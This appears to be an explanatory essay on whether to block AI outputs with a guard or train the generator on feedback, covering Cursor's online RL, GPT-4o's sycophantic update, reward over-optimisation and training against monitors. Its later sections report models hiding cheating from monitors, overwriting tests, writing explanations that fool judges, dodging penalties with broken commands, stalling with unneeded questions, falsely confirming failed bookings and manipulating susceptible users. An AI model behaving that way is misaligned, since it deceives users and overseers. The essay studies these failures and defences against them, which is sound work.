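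In production, PinSieve passed 41.99% of the items it checked, up from 20.48% for the previous system, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower. Gao and colleagues then tested ways of retraining it each month on six months of past data. They measured the share of bad items missed when the model passed the half of items with the lowest scores. That share averaged 21.69% without retraining, 17.73% with retraining on random samples, and 13.29% with retraining on a mixture of random, recent and uncertain examples. Automatic checks kept the share of bad items and the distribution of scores in this mixture close to those in real traffic.

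Retraining only on the model's known errors led to a miss rate of 71.92% in the final month, compared with 15.56% for retraining on random samples. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to a distorted set of labels. Zhang and Ren improved IBM's self-harm classifier by adding its false alarms to the training data, but they used a varied selection of those errors alongside the original examples of self-harm.

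*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when a model's scores determine which items reviewers audit, a simple estimate can stay biased however many items they audit, unless it corrects for that selection.

### When random exposure is too dangerous

Showing a programmer a few useless suggestions does little harm, but sending patients answers that a guard has flagged as encouraging suicide, to see how they react, would be unacceptable. If a guard blocks 10,000 answers a month and half of them are dangerous, releasing 1% at random would deliver about 50 dangerous answers a month. The patients haven't agreed to the risk, and some of the harm may be irreversible. Their reactions would also be poor labels, since people often can't tell that medical advice is wrong.

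Blocked answers still exist, so a reviewer can read a random sample of them without any reaching a user. A bank can't check its rejected applicants this way, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Reviewing blocked answers works best when the label describes the text, such as whether it gives a wrong dose. A reviewer would have more trouble judging whether a particular programmer would have accepted a line of code that was never shown, since that depends partly on what the programmer was doing.

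*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' judgements to fill in missing labels where the experts are consistent. When experts disagree, as the psychologists did on many of MindGuard's unsafe messages, several reviewers should label each answer.

Reviewing dangerous text can also harm the reviewers. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a language model labels most of a random sample, and trained professionals check a smaller part under procedures meant to protect their wellbeing. The labels are for measurement only and don't trigger action against anyone's content.

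### Cursor trains the generator

Cursor considered a separate filter like Copilot's but decided against it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they wanted to use what their generator, Tab, had already learned about code. They also wanted Tab itself to avoid producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with reinforcement learning, using users' responses as the reward.

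In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a generator that maximises its reward will make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and otherwise show nothing. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Engineers can change a filter's threshold at once because it is applied after training, but a generator trained this way has to learn a new one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion, which may reduce the preference for fragments.

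Training follows a policy gradient, which makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. The update is based on

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the code, a is the action (a particular suggestion or none), π(a | s) is the probability that the generator chooses a in state s, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the generator's parameters.

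The method needs some randomness in the generator's choices. If the generator never made suggestions in a certain situation, there would be no feedback on whether users wanted them, which is the selective labels problem again. The random choices serve the same purpose as random exposure in a filter.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the number of opportunities was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). JetBrains' filters probably lost some useful completions. A trained generator can avoid this loss by improving the suggestions it still makes, while a filter can only remove suggestions. But these are different products with different users, and Jackson and colleagues don't describe how they ran their comparison, so the results don't establish that training would beat a filter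 within the same product.

### What made training practical

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, about 145 times the number of replies BlenderBot 3 wrote in its first three and a half months. The filter in the Copilot study learned from fewer than 170,000 suggestions. Rewards based on individual responses are noisy, and having many of them helps average out the noise.

Cursor also gets new data quickly. The policy gradient formula holds only for actions chosen by the current version of the generator, so each update makes the existing data outdated. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update, and Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Included Health's clinical review, by contrast, took seven weeks.

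Releasing Tab this often is acceptable because a slightly worse version only annoys programmers for a couple of hours, and they can ignore its suggestions. An untested version of a medical chatbot, by contrast, could injure someone before the next update.

Even under these conditions, a generator can learn to exploit how a company calculates its reward. Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the team at first discarded examples containing invalid commands. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The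 team fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

Microsoft now trains Copilot's generator too, with a reward that depends only indirectly on users' responses. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model and a set of fixed rules judge each suggestion as pass or fail. The team used recorded acceptances and rejections to refine the judge's instructions over 24 rounds, and tests new versions on users before release. The training data also include cases where the right response is to suggest nothing. This method doesn't need a new release for every update, because the judge can score suggestions that no user has seen.

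Separate controls are still useful after training. Microsoft compared two groups with the same generator, and in one group the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again in another form. Dismissals fell by 22.4% with that change, and the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of faults that programmers overlook, because accepting a line with a hidden security flaw produces the same positive signal as accepting a sound one. For this reason, the version of Copilot that GitHub described in 2023 had a separate guard for insecure code, such as passwords written directly into a program. The guard used language models to imitate the tools that check code for known flaws, and it replaced the suggestions it blocked with alternatives.

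## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: user ratings as a training reward

Cursor improved its code model by training it on users' responses, but OpenAI had a worse result when it gave users' ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

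OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because these changes were made together, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on ratings. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

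A made-up example shows how a new signal can outweigh an old one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer earns more when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w > 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w,

which is true for w below 0.375. Above that weight, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers honesty.

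### Why the tests missed it

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well.

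The A/B test measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A model that gets good ratings by flattering users will do well on such a test.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early use for two days. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good.

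A guard trained on the same ratings would probably not have blocked the flattering answers, because users who liked them had labelled them good. But it would not have made the generator more flattering, because wrong labels only make a guard miss some of the bad answers that the generator already writes. Using wrong ratings as a reward trains the generator to write more of them.

### When a rising reward hides falling quality

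Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that answers look better without being better. This is over-optimisation, in which training raises a measurable stand-in for quality (the proxy reward) so much that true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model, called "gold" scores, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the larger model's preferences, then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

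The team optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

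Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more data were also less prone to over-optimisation.

A filter also selects among answers, but it changes their distribution much less. If it passes a share s of the generator's answers, the KL divergence between the answers it passes and all the generator's answers is −ln s, which is 0.09 for a filter that passes 91%. Keeping the best of ten answers gives a divergence of 1.4, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

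Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons why the two scores separate. One is noise. If the proxy score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, the share of a proxy gain that reflects real quality is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. This noise slows progress but can't make quality fall. The team attributes the fall in quality mainly to optimised answers that no longer resemble the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after answers have become far too long.

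People sometimes prefer an answer that is bad for them. This problem mattered for GPT-4o, but the experiment leaves it out because its gold score was correct by definition.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the amount of feedback limits the gain. In their theoretical model, with M comparisons between answers and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

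√min(log M, K).

The predicted dependence on the number of comparisons, M, fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, although for the smallest proxies log M fitted almost as well as its square root. If the square-root law holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that the distance engineers let the generator move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to log M.

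The trend held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But when many users like flattery, their ratings are biased in the same direction, and collecting more ratings does not average out that bias.

### Training a generator to pass its guard

Engineers can also use a guard's score as a proxy reward when they train a generator. Suppose a generator writes 100 bad answers in every 1,000, and a guard catches 90 of them without blocking any good ones. As an output filter, the guard lets 10 bad answers through. If engineers train the generator to avoid being flagged, bad answers that the guard misses receive as much reward as good ones, so training does nothing to discourage them and may make them more common.

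| Per 1,000 answers | Alarms | Bad answers delivered | Good answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard used as a filter | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Training removes the errors the guard detects | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| Training also adds 50 errors the guard can't detect | 0 | 60 | 940 |

The alarms fall to zero in both trained cases, so engineers can't use them to tell which case they have. In the last case, the generator makes fewer errors than it originally did, but six times as many reach users.

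Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when a penalty favours hidden faults. The analysis concerns cheating, in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task. Let d_O be the probability that a monitor detects open cheating, d_K the probability that it detects concealed cheating, and c the cost of concealment. If detection forfeits a reward of 1, concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

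d_O − d_K > c.

If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, the model does better by concealing its cheating unless concealment itself subtracts more than 0.8 from its reward. On tasks the model is confident it can solve, honest work may earn even more, and then the penalty has the intended effect. On tasks it can't solve, the penalty ends cheating only if d_K > 1 − c − k, where c and k are the amounts that concealment and cheating themselves subtract from the reward. If c and k are both 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating.

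Hochberg notes that an output filter does not change the generator's weights, so it does not select for concealment. However, engineers can reintroduce this selection by choosing between versions of a generator based on how rarely the guard blocks their outputs.

Hochberg also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. Early in training, the penalised model was more capable than one trained without the penalty. After more training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its written reasoning. According to Hochberg, OpenAI cites the risk of such concealment as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

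This kind of training doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI once accidentally let some of its graders see models' written reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* agrees with the company that this made no easily measured difference to the rewards. The reviewer still sees perhaps a 3% chance that the models learned to leave worrying thoughts out of their reasoning.

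### Learning to manipulate the people who rate

A generator trained on user ratings can also raise its reward by influencing the person who gives the rating. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

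In one setting, a booking assistant's tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had safety training.

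The team then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward such encouragement. Background details in the conversation suggested which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else suitable advice. A random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this chatbot scored about the same as the original model.

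To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove problematic ones before training. This often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making one, for example by questioning whether they should travel. The team also tried adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. These did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on the standard tests.

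The researchers designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how many real people would rate this way. They suggest that a guard too weak to clean the training data can still be useful as an output filter. GPT-4o mini detected the therapy chatbot's open encouragement of harm, so it could have blocked many of those answers before delivery. It would have been less reliable at detecting the booking assistant's subtler steering. An output filter would also need the tool's error message to detect a false confirmation, just as a guard for clinical notes needs the transcript.

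### When training against a guard works

Experiments published in November 2026 confirm that generators can learn to evade a guard, but also show that better training methods can reduce the problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. The small model lost some of its reward when a larger language model, acting as judge, detected cheating, but most runs still ended in cheating.

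The small model had learned to make cheating look legitimate. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of cheating answers without the judge and 29% with it. In three runs that the team examined closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random errors. These monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as the real ones, even when they were no more accurate at the start, because random errors contain no pattern for a generator to exploit. A guard's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore poorly predicts how well it will work as a reward.

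The team got its best results on sycophancy. A medical chatbot earned full reward for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Penalties from a basic judge reduced sycophancy somewhat. A lower threshold, easier questions and a more capable judge reduced it by 23.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training. That brought sycophancy down to the level of a chatbot trained without the faulty reward, without making the answers less accurate.

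How the guard's score enters the training also matters, especially for guards that read the generator's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the effect of a penalty into two parts. If C is the penalty on an answer a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the generator gives this answer in situation s, the gradient of the average penalty is

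E[C ∇ log π(a | s)] + E[∇C].

When training reduces the penalty, the first term makes penalised answers less likely. The second term changes the activations so that the same answer gets a lower score, which can disable the detector without improving the answer. In experiments where the team left out the second term, the original detector remained largely reliable.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found a similar difference in a coding model with 20 billion parameters. They built a detector from an earlier version of the model and kept it fixed. When they used its score only to adjust the rewards, cheating stayed near zero in three runs of 720 steps, and the detector still recognised nearly all of a set of known cheating answers. When they trained the model directly to lower the score, the detector no longer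 flagged those answers by the end of training. Wong and colleagues, however, found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift their model's activations away from a detector, so avoiding direct training against the detector isn't a reliable safeguard.

Penalties can reduce cheating overall and still make a guard's scores misleading. Hochberg reanalysed results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier set of experiments with coding models. A large gap between a model's pass rates on the visible test and on all the tests suggested that it was exploiting the visible one. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 runs with the strongest penalty. But it still exceeded 10 points in 75 of the 119 penalised runs in which the detector's average score was low.

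### Practical reasons to block

A guard is useful to the many organisations that pay to use another company's generator and can't change its weights, or can do so only through a limited fine-tuning service. The guard needs only the text of the answer, and sometimes the question and supporting evidence.

A guard is also easier to reverse than a change to the generator, because engineers can switch it off or restore its previous version while the generator keeps running. Retraining the generator can change behaviour unrelated to the flags, because the same weights produce all its answers, so engineers have to test everything again.

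A children's tutor and a service for doctors could share a generator and a guard but set different thresholds for blocking answers. If the flags had been used to train the generator instead, each service might need its own version of the generator.

A filter can also record each blocked answer, along with its score and the guard's version. A reviewer can use the record to overturn a mistake, and an organisation can use it to explain a refusal to a customer or regulator. Training leaves no comparable record, because nobody sees the answers that the generator has learned not to give.

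Finally, there may be too few flags to train a reward model. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than guessing, whatever their size. An accurate chatbot such as Flo Health's produces very few errors to flag. A guard for one kind of fault can work with less data, as Google's hate-speech classifier did, because recognising one fault is easier than judging which of two answers is better.

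### What a filter leaves unfixed

The strongest objection to blocking is that it doesn't improve the generator. In the example above, the filter blocks 90 bad answers per 1,000, but the people who asked those questions get an apology instead of help. A better generator would have answered many of those questions correctly. At a million answers a day, the filter would block 90,000 bad answers and let 10,000 through, and neither number would fall until someone improved the guard or the generator.

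The guard also has to check every answer, which takes time and computing power, although this overhead can be small, as in Anthropic's later design. The faults return wherever the generator runs without its guard, as happened in Anthropic's exchanges with contractors.

Training on feedback can correct faults in the model itself. Meta, for example, improved BlenderBot 3 using a classifier trained on ratings. OpenAI still described ratings as often useful after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The risk depends on how much weight the ratings get and whether anything else checks the result.

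### Using flags without rewarding the absence of alarms

An organisation can improve its generator without training it to avoid the guard's alarms. When a reviewer flags an answer, an expert can write a correct one for the generator to imitate. The generator then learns from a specific good answer and isn't rewarded for finding whatever the guard will pass. Writing corrections takes more work than flagging answers, but Meta's self-feeding chatbot improved after training on users' suggestions of what it should have said.

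Engineers can also look for the cause of a flagged fault. Hochberg recommends repairing the task or test that rewarded cheating, so that it no longer earns a reward whether or not a monitor detects it. Another option is to reward a model for honestly reporting that it can't complete a task. Someone then has to check a sample of these reports, or the model may learn to give up on tasks it could have solved.

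Flags can also help with diagnosis. OpenAI uses reasoning models to check real conversations for signs in users' reactions that an answer failed them, including signs the users may not notice. Once reviewers confirm a failure, it can become a test case for later versions of the generator. If the team uses the test results to choose between versions, it needs new cases for the final check, because the chosen version may have done well on the old ones partly by luck.

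A second guard, kept out of both training and the choice of versions, can reveal hidden errors. Let κ be the share of answers with errors that the generator has learned to hide, d_K the share of these that the training guard detects, and d′_K the share that the independent guard detects. If the two guards are equally good at detecting other errors and neither raises false alarms, the difference between the shares of answers they flag is

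(d′_K − d_K) × κ.

In the last row of the earlier table, the training guard detects none of the 60 bad answers. If the independent guard detects half of them, it flags 30 answers in 1,000, or 3%. The two detection rates differ by 0.5, and dividing 3% by 0.5 gives 6%, the true share of hidden errors.

The comparison fails if the generator's misleading answers fool both guards, as such answers fooled the uninvolved judges in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. The independent guard should therefore use different evidence, such as results from tests the generator had no access to. People should also read a random sample of the answers that both guards pass. With 30 errors left among the 970 unflagged answers, a sample of 200 would contain about six of them.
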